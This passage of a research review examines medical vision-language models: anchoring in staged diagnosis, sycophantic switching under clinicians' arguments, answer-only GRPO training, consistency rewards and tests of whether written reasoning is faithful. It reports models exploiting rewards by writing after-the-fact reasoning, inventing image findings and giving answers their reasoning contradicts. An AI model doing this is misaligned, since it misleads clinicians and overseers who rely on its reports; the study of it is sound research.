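The sequence did worst overall, which is surprising because it most resembles how a doctor works. Nearly all of the loss comes from Gemini and Grok. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of the dialogue and carry errors forward between turns, but GPT-4o and Qwen also had their own earlier answers in the prompt, and their diagnostic accuracy hardly changed.

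Results on the easier questions also suggest that carried-over errors are not the main cause. When the questions were asked in sequence rather than separately, accuracy on the type of scan fell from 100% to 92% for Gemini and from 99% to 85% for Qwen. If that question came first, as the order of the levels implies, no earlier answer could have misled them. Grok's accuracy on the body part fell from 87% to 59%, and errors about the type of scan are unlikely to explain that drop, because Grok identified the type correctly 99% of the time in the sequence.

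The format of the dialogue may be the cause instead. Zhou and colleagues marked an answer wrong if they could not extract a choice from it, so a model that replied in an unexpected way would lose points without making a medical mistake.

Asking the questions together doesn't remove the influence of earlier answers either, because the model still writes its diagnosis after its answers about the organ and the lesion. But it receives every question in advance, and the options for a later question can give away an earlier answer. For example, a list of possible kidney diseases reveals that the organ is a kidney. This would explain why asking together improved accuracy by 6 to 17 points on the organ but only 1 to 7 points on the diagnosis.

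A direct test would replace the model's earlier answers with correct ones in some runs and wrong ones in others. If a wrong answer about the lesion made the diagnosis less accurate, the model would be relying on that answer over the image. DrVD-Bench's three formats can't test for this, and the models it evaluated date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Poor first lists and good final diagnoses

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each case moves in stages from the differential diagnosis, a list of plausible conditions, to tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. Earlier answers stayed in the models' context, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings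 off.

The models did worst on the differential diagnosis, where failure rates often exceeded 80%, and best on the final diagnosis. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once they had comprehensive data.

Much of this contrast may come from the scoring. The questions ask the model to select every option that applies, and an answer fails unless it includes all the correct options and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others (invented figures). It will get all eight right 0.8⁸, or 17%, of the time, and so fail 83% of such questions. The paper's regression, which seems to give credit for partly correct answers, puts differential diagnoses only about 21 points below final diagnoses.

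The lists score much higher on a more lenient measure, which passes a list that includes the correct diagnosis even if it has several wrong entries. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, a study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1 included the correct diagnosis in its differential in 78.3% of 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and listed it first in 52%. These cases were also different from the earlier ones.

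Rao and colleagues interpret their results as premature closure and write that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". Their failure rates can't confirm this, because a list fails if it is too short, which would fit premature closure, but also if it includes one condition too many, which suggests the opposite.

The model receives new information between the stages, which may justify a different diagnosis, so the gap between them is not evidence of self-contradiction either. To count real contradictions, a researcher would have to compare each final diagnosis with what the same model wrote earlier and judge whether the new evidence justified the change.

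If anything, the results are evidence against strong anchoring on these cases, because most final diagnoses were correct even though the models' flawed first lists were still in the context. But the later stages may have made the diagnosis obvious, and some models may have seen these public cases in training.

### When the text points one way and the image another

The patient's history can act like a first impression, especially if it strongly suggests one disease. To find out whether a model follows the history or the image, a researcher could show it the same scan with a matching history, a conflicting history and no history. The run without a history is needed to check that the model can detect the finding from the image alone. If it can't, a wrong answer with the conflicting history doesn't show that the history overrode the image.

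*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of low back pain by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, included questions in which the patient's history deliberately conflicted with the scan. The researchers tested ten models in November 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only five questions used images, and only two of those had this conflict. On these two, the models averaged 3.35 out of 5. They usually got the main diagnosis right but missed secondary conditions that appeared only on the scan.

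One of the two patients had ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The text mentioned a positive test for HLA-B27, a genetic marker of the disease, and the models mostly diagnosed the disease correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models were basing their diagnosis on the text and describing the image to match.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test can't establish it. The text pointed to the correct main diagnosis, so following it was not a mistake. The models may also have been unable to read the scans at all, since they averaged only 1.70 out of 4 on the three questions that just asked them to interpret images. In that case, the history filled a gap in the evidence rather than overriding any of it.

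A model can even be misled by a history it has made up. The RadLE prompt for the Spigelian hernia contained no information about the patient, but in its trace GPT-5 mentions an earlier intussusception and "previous diagnoses like Crohn's". It gives those previous diagnoses as a reason for favouring a twisted bowel, which became its final diagnosis. Datta and colleagues deleted all chat histories before each new case, so GPT-5 probably invented these details.

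### When a doctor's opinion conflicts with the facts

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran a much larger controlled test, but it used only text. They gave 21 configurations of eight models 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and ran each case 20 times. In one condition, the models received only the case. In another, they also received the opinion of a doctor whose list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one.

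The misleading opinion reduced the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points without reasoning but only 1.7 to 4.4 with it, and Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed, so the newest models mostly followed the facts of the case. An expert's opinion raised the share by 20.4 points, though the models could have copied the correct diagnosis from the expert's list.

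Lopez and colleagues also measured how firmly models hold on to a diagnosis. Each model chose one diagnosis from its own list, and a doctor then argued for a different one. The test included only runs in which the correct diagnosis was on the model's list.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right after a correct argument | Switched from right to wrong after a plausible but incorrect argument |
|---|---|---|
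| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |

GPT-4o showed almost no anchoring, but only because it agreed with nearly every argument. GPT-5 with reasoning resisted incorrect arguments, but it also kept its own wrong diagnosis about three times in four when the doctor argued for the right one. Reasoning made a wrong first diagnosis much harder to correct, although it also made GPT-5 more selective. With reasoning, a correct argument changed its diagnosis about four times as often as an incorrect one, compared with about twice as often without reasoning.

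This is stronger evidence of anchoring than a single trace, because the correct diagnosis was already on the model's list and the doctor had given reasons for it. Still, the doctor offered arguments but no new test results, so the experiment doesn't show how these models would respond to a biopsy report. The cases were also text, so it can't show whether a model would set aside what it had detected in an image.

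When the doctor's message began with a statement that the doctor was not confident, GPT-5 without reasoning recovered the accuracy it had lost to misleading opinions. For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's own list before telling it what the doctor thinks.

### A system that has to ask for its evidence

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) has achieved much better results on staged cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced it together with a benchmark of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a short case summary and must request everything else from a "gatekeeper" model, which reveals a finding only in response to a specific question. MAI-DxO uses language models to simulate a panel of physicians that proposes likely diagnoses and selects the most useful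 questions and tests.

King and Nori (2025) report in Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of the cases correctly, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. McKay gives the physicians' accuracy as 20% in *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*. A peer-reviewed study followed in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), MAI-DxO was again more accurate than generalist physicians, on two sets of cases, and its tests had a lower estimated cost. The consultations were simulated, with no real patients.

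MAI-DxO's design could reduce anchoring in two ways. First, it has to choose its next test, and a test is useful only if its result could favour one diagnosis over another. ClinMM-Bench, by contrast, gives every model the same evidence in a fixed order, so a model can keep its first diagnosis without looking for evidence against it. Second, MAI-DxO's panel of simulated physicians keeps several diagnoses under consideration, which should make premature closure less likely. However, if the same language model plays all the physicians, they may share a first impression.

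The design also makes the task easier because the gatekeeper supplies findings, so the system has to do little of the scan reading itself. On MedThinkVQA, an expert's summary of the images nearly doubled GPT-5's accuracy. MAI-DxO's 85% is therefore not comparable with GPT-5's 34% on ClinMM-Bench, where the models had to interpret the images themselves. The comparison with physicians also doesn't separate the panel's contribution to accuracy from that of the underlying language models.

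A system that has to ask for evidence may request only the tests that would support the diagnosis it favours, and the gatekeeper will then never reveal the findings against that diagnosis. The high accuracy suggests that this seldom led to a wrong diagnosis, but counting how often the panel started with a wrong diagnosis and later abandoned it would measure anchoring directly.

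## How training on final answers separates the answer from the reasoning

Training may weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and its diagnosis. Many reasoning models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a program scores them. The score often depends only on the final answer, because a program can easily check a multiple-choice letter but not a paragraph of medical reasoning. GRPO usually works this way, although Jung and colleagues changed it in MRPO so that individual reasoning steps get their own penalties.

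### One score for every word

GRPO scores a group of answers to the same question against each other. Each answer i earns a reward rᵢ, which in the simplest case is 1 if the final option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

All tokens in the answer share this advantage, and training makes them more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

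Suppose the question shows a chest X-ray with over-inflated lungs and offers four options: normal, emphysema (the correct answer), pneumonia and heart failure. Suppose also that a group of four answers to this question earns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation of the rewards are then both 0.5.

| Reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
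| Low diaphragms, over-inflated lungs (correct) | Emphysema | 1 | +1 |
| White patches in both lungs (invented) | Emphysema | 1 | +1 |
| Low diaphragms, over-inflated lungs (correct) | Normal | 0 | −1 |
| White patches in both lungs (invented) | Pneumonia | 0 | −1 |

The third answer repeats GPT-5's error. Only its last word is wrong, but GRPO also makes the model less likely to write the correct findings. The second answer is a lucky guess, and GRPO makes the model more likely to write about the white patches it invented.

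The penalty for a wrong answer grows as the model improves. If three of the four answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) attributes this bluntness to the lack of a critic, a second model that estimates the chance of success at each step. The paper shows that with a critic, a step's advantage would equal the change in that chance. The low diaphragms would then get credit for making "emphysema" more likely, and the word "normal" would get most of the blame.

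Even without a critic, some of the unfairness averages out over many questions. As an invented example, suppose half of a model's answers contain sound reasoning, and 80% of those are right, compared with 40% of the rest. In large groups, answers with sound reasoning then get an average advantage of about +0.41 and those with faulty reasoning about −0.41, so training favours sound reasoning overall. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes a mathematical case for this view, based on text-only language models.

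But the benefit depends on how much the answer relies on the reasoning. If the model takes its answer straight from the image and is right 60% of the time whatever reasoning it writes, both averages are zero. Training then does nothing to keep the reasoning sound, and the answers can improve even if the reasoning doesn't. Multiple-choice questions weaken the incentive further, because a model with worthless reasoning still guesses right a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with two.

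### Measuring the mismatch before and after GRPO

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines both kinds of mismatch in multiple-choice questions about videos and mathematical images. One example is Video-R1-7B, an open model already trained with GRPO. On MMVU, a test with specialist videos, 18.4% of its outputs had correct reasoning but a wrong answer, and 2.5% had wrong reasoning but a right answer. The model got about 37% of the questions wrong, so roughly half of its wrong answers followed correct reasoning.

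To find out what GRPO contributed, the researchers compared two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One was trained only on written examples of reasoning, and the other was then also trained with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each final answer was consistent with the reasoning before it, and the consistency rate is the share of tested outputs it judged consistent. Human experts also checked 50 outputs from each test. The last row of the table gives the results for ACRE, the researchers' own training method.

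| Version | MathVista, LLM judge | MathVista, experts | MMVU, LLM judge | MMVU, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 85.2% | 88% | 82.3% | 86% |
| After GRPO | 81.3% | 82% | 79.7% | 82% |
| After ACRE instead | 87.5% | 90% | 82.8% | 86% |

The judge's figures fell only slightly, by 3.9 and 2.6 points. The experts found falls of 6 and 4 points, but with 50 outputs per test, those amount to three outputs and two. Most of the mismatch also existed before GRPO. On MathVista, it affected 14.8% of outputs before and 18.7% after.

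The model did better after GRPO on a different test. Huang and colleagues kept the video and the written reasoning fixed, shuffled the options and asked for a new answer. On MMVU, the model chose the same option 31.4% of the time before GRPO and 49.8% after it. Before GRPO, the model often ended its reasoning with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)", and after the shuffle, C stood for a different option. GRPO made the model less dependent on the letter, although its answers fitted its reasoning slightly less well.

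### Larger effects in later studies

Studies from 2026 found larger changes. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rewards for the final answer alone. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of outputs with both a right answer and consistent reasoning only rose from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly all of the accuracy gain therefore came from right answers with inconsistent reasoning, which rose from 1.7% to 6.2% of outputs. In one example, the model worked out that X was −11 and then answered 10. Because 10 was correct, this output earned the full reward.

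In *Faithful GRPO* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, 1,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of inconsistent outputs rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) reports that consistency first rose under GRPO and then fell while the model kept improving at the puzzles, so the problem might not appear in a short training run.

*CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, about 719,000 responses from four small Qwen models at early, middle and late stages of training. GPT-5 judged the responses for consistency. Inconsistency between reasoning and answer persisted throughout training and often grew. It was less common in simple visual questions than in mathematics and puzzles, which need more steps.

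Cao and colleagues found that when the reasoning and the answer disagreed, the answer was right more often than the reasoning. We would expect this from training on answers alone, but Huang and colleagues found the reverse in Video-R1-7B. The conflict is hard to resolve because the two studies used different tasks, models and judges.

Cao and colleagues also count an output as inconsistent if its reasoning reaches no conclusion. By this rule, one 2-billion-parameter model was inconsistent in 100% of its outputs on a puzzle test. It was probably writing empty reasoning rather than contradicting itself every time.

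Answer-based training can also improve reasoning that starts out poor. *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026) studied language models that extract diseases from written radiology reports. Ordinary fine-tuning had damaged the models' ability to explain their answers, and GRPO partly restored it. Two measures of reasoning quality improved in eight of nine groups of reports. Radiologists also compared shuffled explanations from before and after GRPO, but they checked them against the report and the correct diseases, not the model's own answer.

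These experiments used fairly small open models, and OpenAI has not published the rewards it used to train GPT-5, so the experiments can't show why GPT-5 called the over-inflated lungs normal.

### Rewarding agreement

ACRE turns the shuffling test into part of the training. After the model has written its reasoning and chosen an option, the software shuffles the options and asks the model to choose again from the same image and reasoning. It then adds a bonus to the ordinary reward:

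- 1 if both answers are right
- 0.9 if exactly one is right
- 0.3 if the model gives the same wrong answer twice
- 0 if it gives two different wrong answers

An earlier method, *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025), uses a second copy of the model instead of requiring a second answer. The copy changes only slowly during training. For each right answer, it computes how probable that answer is, given the video, the question and the written reasoning. The answer earns a bonus of 0.5 if this probability is at least about as high as the average for right answers in its group. Wrong answers get no bonus, even when they match the reasoning.

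The table applies both methods to the chest X-ray example to show how they differ. It assumes that ACRE's second answer follows the reasoning and that only the first answer earns the GRPO-CARE bonus.

| Output | GRPO | ACRE | GRPO-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | +1.00 | +1.02 | +1.35 |
| Invented findings, lucky guess | +1.00 | +0.88 | +0.58 |
| Sound reasoning, wrong answer | −1.00 | −0.53 | −0.96 |
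| Invented findings, wrong answer | −1.00 | −1.38 | −0.96 |

ACRE nearly halves the penalty for correct findings that end in the wrong diagnosis, but it hardly reduces the reward for a lucky guess. GRPO-CARE does the opposite. ACRE suits an error like GPT-5's better because it preserves more of the model's tendency to report the right findings.

Compared with plain GRPO, ACRE raised average accuracy from 61.5% to 63.7% on three video benchmarks and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two mathematics benchmarks, but training took 24% longer. Most of the video gain came from MMVU. Huang and colleagues also used MMVU to compare bonus sizes, so the best result there may slightly overstate the improvement, though every bonus size they tried beat plain GRPO on that test.

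GRPO-CARE had a larger effect. On videos of everyday tasks, where the model has to choose the next action, GPT-4.1 judged 57.9% of outputs consistent after GRPO and 82.4% after GRPO-CARE. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. But about half of the improvement in consistency came from removing the penalty that GRPO normally uses to keep the model close to its original version. Without the penalty, GRPO alone reached 70.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty restricts the reasoning more than the answer because the reasoning is much longer.

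Both methods could give a bonus to reasoning that doesn't support the answer. The model sees the image or video again when it chooses its second answer, and GRPO-CARE's slow copy also sees it when scoring the first. Either could reach the right option from the image or video without using the reasoning.

Results from other methods suggest that a model can become more consistent without losing accuracy. Jia and colleagues had a language model rank the right answers to each question by the quality of their reasoning. This raised accuracy to 55.9%, and only 1.2% of outputs had a right answer that was inconsistent with the reasoning. The constrained version of GRPO in *Faithful GRPO* reached 67.2% accuracy with 1.7% of outputs inconsistent. Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier to score how well the reasoning and answer agree. With this classifier, a 7-billion-parameter model's inconsistency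 on a puzzle test fell from 16.3% to 3.4%. On MathVision, though, their smallest model became less accurate and less consistent.

### Consistency rewards in medical models

Three medical systems use something called a consistency reward, but each rewards a different kind of agreement.

| System | What the reward compares | Effect of adding the reward | Were contradictions counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
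| MedAD-R1 | Reasoning with the image and with the answer | Accuracy 92.8% → 95.1%, consistency 93.7% → 97.3% | Yes, as a separate score |
| MedFact-R1 | Reasoning with the answer | Accuracy 96.8% → 97.6% | No |
| Med3D-R1 | Reasoning with the radiologist's report | Radiologist's rating of clinical correctness 3.13 → 3.53 out of 5 | No |

*MedAD-R1* gives the most direct medical evidence. Its developers trained a model with only 0.8 billion parameters on 16 public collections of medical images. During reinforcement learning, MedGemma-4B answered five yes-or-no questions about each output: whether the image supported the findings, whether the reasoning addressed the question, whether it supported the answer, whether it was free of invented findings, and whether it was free of contradictions. The consistency reward was the share of favourable replies, and the model received it only if its answer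 was right.

Rewarding only correct answers during training raised accuracy from 90.9% to 92.8% and lowered consistency from 94.35% to 93.71%. Consistency also fell in the studies of general models, but the drop here is only 0.64 points and could reflect chance differences between training runs. Adding the consistency reward improved both measures. The developers used different judges for training and testing, so the model wasn't just learning to satisfy the judge used in training.

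The measured rate of contradiction depends heavily on the method of counting. For the separate contradiction score, judges saw the image, the reasoning and the answer, and found a contradiction in 0.5% of outputs before reinforcement learning and 0.3% after the full training. Judges who saw only the question, the options and the reasoning inferred an answer different from the model's in 5.4% of outputs before and 2.7% after, roughly ten times as many. Some of these mismatches are probably wrong inferences by the judges, but judges who know the answer may be too ready to accept the reasoning as support for it.

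A low consistency score can also mean that a model's reasoning is too vague to imply an answer. MedVLM-R1, an earlier medical model whose developers mainly rewarded right answers, scored only 38.9% on this test, but in another 54.9% of its outputs the judges could not infer any answer. We can't attribute this to reinforcement learning, because LLaVA-Med, which learned from examples, did even worse.

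The questions in this test are also mostly easier than diagnosis. The model has to name the type of scan or the body part, or say whether anything is abnormal. Fewer than 1% of the questions ask which disease the image shows.

In *MEDFACT-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and eye images. The model earned 1 point when GPT-4 judged that its reasoning supported its answer and lost half a point otherwise. On one chest X-ray test, adding this reward to its other rewards raised accuracy from 96.77% to 97.63%, or about 22 more right answers out of 2,573. The published results measure only accuracy and related scores, so they don't show whether the reasoning became more consistent with the answers.

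The model can earn the consistency reward even when its answer is wrong. If all parts of the reward count equally and all else is the same, a coherent argument for a wrong answer scores 1, with one point for consistency and none for accuracy. A right answer with reasoning that doesn't support it scores only 0.5, because it gains one point for accuracy and loses half a point for consistency.

In *Med3D-R1*, Lai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a model for three-dimensional chest CT scans. Their consistency reward measures how closely the model's reasoning matches the radiologist's report, regardless of the final answer. If the reasoning described over-inflated lungs but the final answer was "normal", the model could still receive the full consistency reward and lose only the points for accuracy.

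Reinforcement learning as a whole raised Med3D-R1's accuracy from 27.1% to 41.9% on one test and from 26.6% to 45.0% on another, where guessing would give 25%. A radiologist and a language model both rated the reasoning higher with the consistency reward than without it. But when the researchers told the trained model to answer without reasoning first, it scored 40.3% and 43.8%, so most of the gain in accuracy evidently didn't require written reasoning.

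Two other medical studies provide little evidence about contradictions between reasoning and answers. *When Models Learn to Ask Why* also rewards coherence, but between neighbouring reasoning steps. Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, used a consistency-aware form of GRPO but measured only accuracy. They found that reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable on questions they could already answer correctly at least once in 16 attempts. Such a gain could leave the quality of the reasoning unchanged.

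### Satisfying the reward without reasoning better

A model can earn a consistency reward by choosing the answer that fits its findings, as intended, or by reporting findings that fit its answer. On the over-inflated chest X-ray, a model could leave out any mention of the low diaphragms, write that the lungs look clear and answer "normal". This would remove the contradiction, which was the only sign that the diagnosis was wrong.

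MedAD-R1 and GRPO-CARE only reward a match between explanation and answer when the answer is right, so a wrong answer with a matching explanation gets no bonus in training. But a model that picks the right answer from the image and then writes an explanation to match still gets the full bonus. It may later do the same with wrong answers.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, compares this kind of reasoning to a "defense attorney" who argues for a conclusion already reached. According to the survey, rewarding individual steps does not rule out such reasoning, because models can learn to write steps that look logical but have no bearing on the answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, warns that too much training on the reasoning text can teach models to hide their intentions.

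Training examples may encourage the same habit. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the examples for MedAD-R1 with the correct answer in its prompt, as in *OpenMedReason*. The developers told it to start from the image and to say when the evidence was insufficient. Human reviewers then had about 38% of the final examples revised or regenerated. These steps should have removed many bad arguments, though perhaps not all.

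A model can also exploit a weak judge. *CLARity* (2025) found that very small judges miss inconsistencies, and that judges with about 7 billion parameters can detect them but may lack the specialist knowledge to tell real reasoning from a plausible shortcut. It first trains the model to discuss each answer option explicitly, which makes the reasoning easier to check, and then rewards consistency. Even a judge with a good record may be unreliable. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that judges often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

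Some evidence suggests that greater consistency does not always come with more accurate answers. Chen and colleagues tried a variant in which the slow copy had to produce the answer again from the reasoning. It reached the highest consistency in their study, 86.4%, but scored four points below GRPO-CARE on the hardest videos. They attribute the lower score to random variation in the repeated answers. In MedAD-R1, giving the consistency reward most of the weight lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.9%. These results don't prove that the models were fitting their reasoning to a chosen answer, but they do show that a higher consistency score is not enough to conclude that a model reasons better.

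Other results suggest real improvement. In MedAD-R1, the independent judges found that the image supported the reasoning in 97.4% of outputs after the full training, up from 95.2% before reinforcement learning. Image support would not necessarily have risen if the model had only adjusted its explanations to match its answers. However, the training also rewarded image support directly, so this improvement may have nothing to do with the agreement between reasoning and answer. Researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too to find out whether the answer depends on it.

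MedAD-R1's five checks can miss omitted findings, because the one about the image covers only the findings that the model mentions, so a trace that leaves out the low diaphragms could pass. Med3D-R1's comparison with the radiologist's report can penalise the omission, but it doesn't cover the answer. A reward that combined the two would discourage both omissions and contradictions, at least for images that come with a report.

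## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A contradiction points to a faulty inference only if the model uses its written steps to reach the answer. GPT-5 may have reached "normal" as soon as it processed the over-inflated chest X-ray, and would then have given that diagnosis whatever it wrote about the diaphragms. In that case the trace and the diagnosis are only loosely connected, and teaching the model to draw better conclusions from its findings wouldn't help. Training on final answers can loosen the connection. Jin and colleagues found flawed explanations for a third of GPT-4V's correct answers, which suggests that the connection is often loose.

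A trace is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends testing whether traces are faithful before using them as evidence of reasoning. Few of the studies that count contradictions run this test.

### Changing one step and keeping the rest

The usual test is to alter one step of the model's written reasoning, keep the image, the question and the other steps fixed, and have the model answer again. If the answer changes to fit the altered step, it depends on that step. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested language models this way, adding mistakes to their reasoning or cutting it short. The same year, Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in prompts and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them.

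Altering a step in a model's reasoning can change its answer even when the model doesn't rely on that reasoning. The model might react to any disturbance of the text, or it might follow the altered step only because it follows whatever text someone supplies. *Position, Not Provenance* (July 2026) tries to separate both effects from real dependence on the reasoning. It tests two small open medical models, LLaVA-Med-7B and MedGemma-4B, on 1,000 VQA-RAD questions each. The main results come from the 515 and 521 questions with a fixed choice of answers, nearly all of them yes or no.

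The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o-mini then changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the size of an organ or the side of a lesion, and records the answer that the new text implies. For example, LLaVA-Med wrote that "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged". If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, changing "enlarged" to "normal" implies the answer "no". A question counts as eligible only if the implied answer differs from the model's baseline answer. The main score is

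Mediation Faithfulness Score = questions on which the model gives the implied answer ÷ eligible questions

A model that reacts only to the fact that its reasoning was edited, and not to what the edit says, scores lower on this measure than on a count of changed answers, but the two scores are almost the same for yes-or-no questions. The paper therefore adds a control in which GPT-4o-mini rewords the reasoning without changing any facts. Rewording changed at most 3.3% of the answers, so the models were responding to the content of the edits.

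To test for deference, the researchers deliver the same edited text in different ways. They put it in the prompt as "Evidence", with or without an instruction to rely on it alone, or attribute it to a particular source. They also place it in the model's own output, as if the model had written it, and let the model add only the answer. The table shows how often each model then gave the answer the text implied.

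| Where the edited reasoning appears | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's own output | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| In the prompt as "Evidence", with the instruction | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| In the prompt as "Evidence", no instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| In the prompt as "Your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |
| In the prompt as a senior radiologist's note | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| In the prompt as a medical student's note | 24.0% | 42.5% |

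The instruction made no real difference to LLaVA-Med, but it accounts for 9 of MedGemma's 56 points, or about a sixth of its compliance. MedGemma also followed text slightly more often when the prompt attributed it to a senior radiologist rather than a student. LLaVA-Med didn't, and it followed text least often when the prompt described the text as LLaVA-Med's own.

Both models followed the edited text most often when it was placed in their own output, with no label or instruction to trust it. In the paper's comparison of questions eligible under both conditions, the rate was higher than with the "Evidence" prompt by 39.8 points for LLaVA-Med and 4.9 for MedGemma. MedGemma's difference is small partly because the prompt included an instruction to trust the text. Without that instruction, the difference is about 15 points.

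The researchers conclude that both models use their stated reasoning on most questions. When they don't, the edit to their reasoning produces an artificial self-contradiction. MedGemma kept its original answer on 38.4% of the eligible questions, even though its edited reasoning implied the opposite. It may have been right to do so in many of these cases, because the edit had made a true statement false and the image was still available. A model can evidently disregard a false step in its reasoning without noting this in its output.

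### Following a step without needing it

Both models usually gave the same answer without written reasoning. When the researchers asked the questions with only the image, LLaVA-Med's answers matched those it gave with its original reasoning on 89.5% of the eligible questions, and MedGemma's matched on 82.0%. Editing the reasoning could change the answer, but that doesn't show that the reasoning normally produces it. The models may have drawn the answer from the image and then written reasoning that agreed with it.

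The edits also test a simpler kind of dependence than diagnosis requires. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words and MedGemma's 30, so changing the decisive detail nearly states the new answer. The models did best on edits to whether something was present (86.0% for LLaVA-Med and 74.3% for MedGemma) when the text was in their own output. LLaVA-Med did worst on edits that swapped left and right, at 17.2%, and MedGemma did worst on edits to the density of a structure, at 38.5%, though these figures come from only 29 and 52 questions. Edits to a diagnosis were even rarer, so the experiment provides little evidence about the step from a finding to a disease, where GPT-5 made its error.

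LLaVA-Med's high score may also reflect weak use of images. When the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey one, LLaVA-Med changed its answer after an edit only 2.4 points more often, compared with 12.4 points for MedGemma. They take the small effect as a sign that LLaVA-Med's answers retain more of the visual evidence. But removing the image would also have little effect if the model barely used it, and the edited text would then have more influence on the answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that LLaVA-Med-7B kept all its correct answers to questions about chest X-rays when it received random noise or a photograph of a cat instead.

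Other experiments also show that writing before answering can change the answer. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedGemma-4B on 200 skin images with the main lesion covered. When the model answered directly, it gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When it had to describe the image first, it declined to diagnose in 72% of cases. The request for a description may itself have made the model more cautious, so the written description may not explain the whole change. Wu and colleagues measured lower accuracy with step-by-step prompts, which is also hard to explain if the written steps had no influence.

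### Correct answers without the image

If a model gives the right diagnosis without an image, the findings in its explanation can't have produced the diagnosis. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research tested this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a series of stress tests that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. They removed the images from quiz questions in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 *New England Journal* questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 *JAMA* questions.

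Many of those questions include a patient history that may be enough for a diagnosis. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Some consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
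| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored so low because it usually replied that it could not view the image, which was the right response. The other models seem to have relied on the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, the same as guessing. The models may have seen these public questions in training, or learned which of several related diseases tends to be the answer in a quiz.

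Gu and colleagues also found that the models' explanations described visual features of images the models had never received, but they don't count these cases. In the main tests, the prompt allowed the models to give only their chosen option, and the researchers asked for the GPT-5 explanations shown in the paper afterwards. An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have produced that answer. The invented findings show that a model can write convincing support for an answer it reached in another way, but not how often it does this when it writes its reasoning before the answer.

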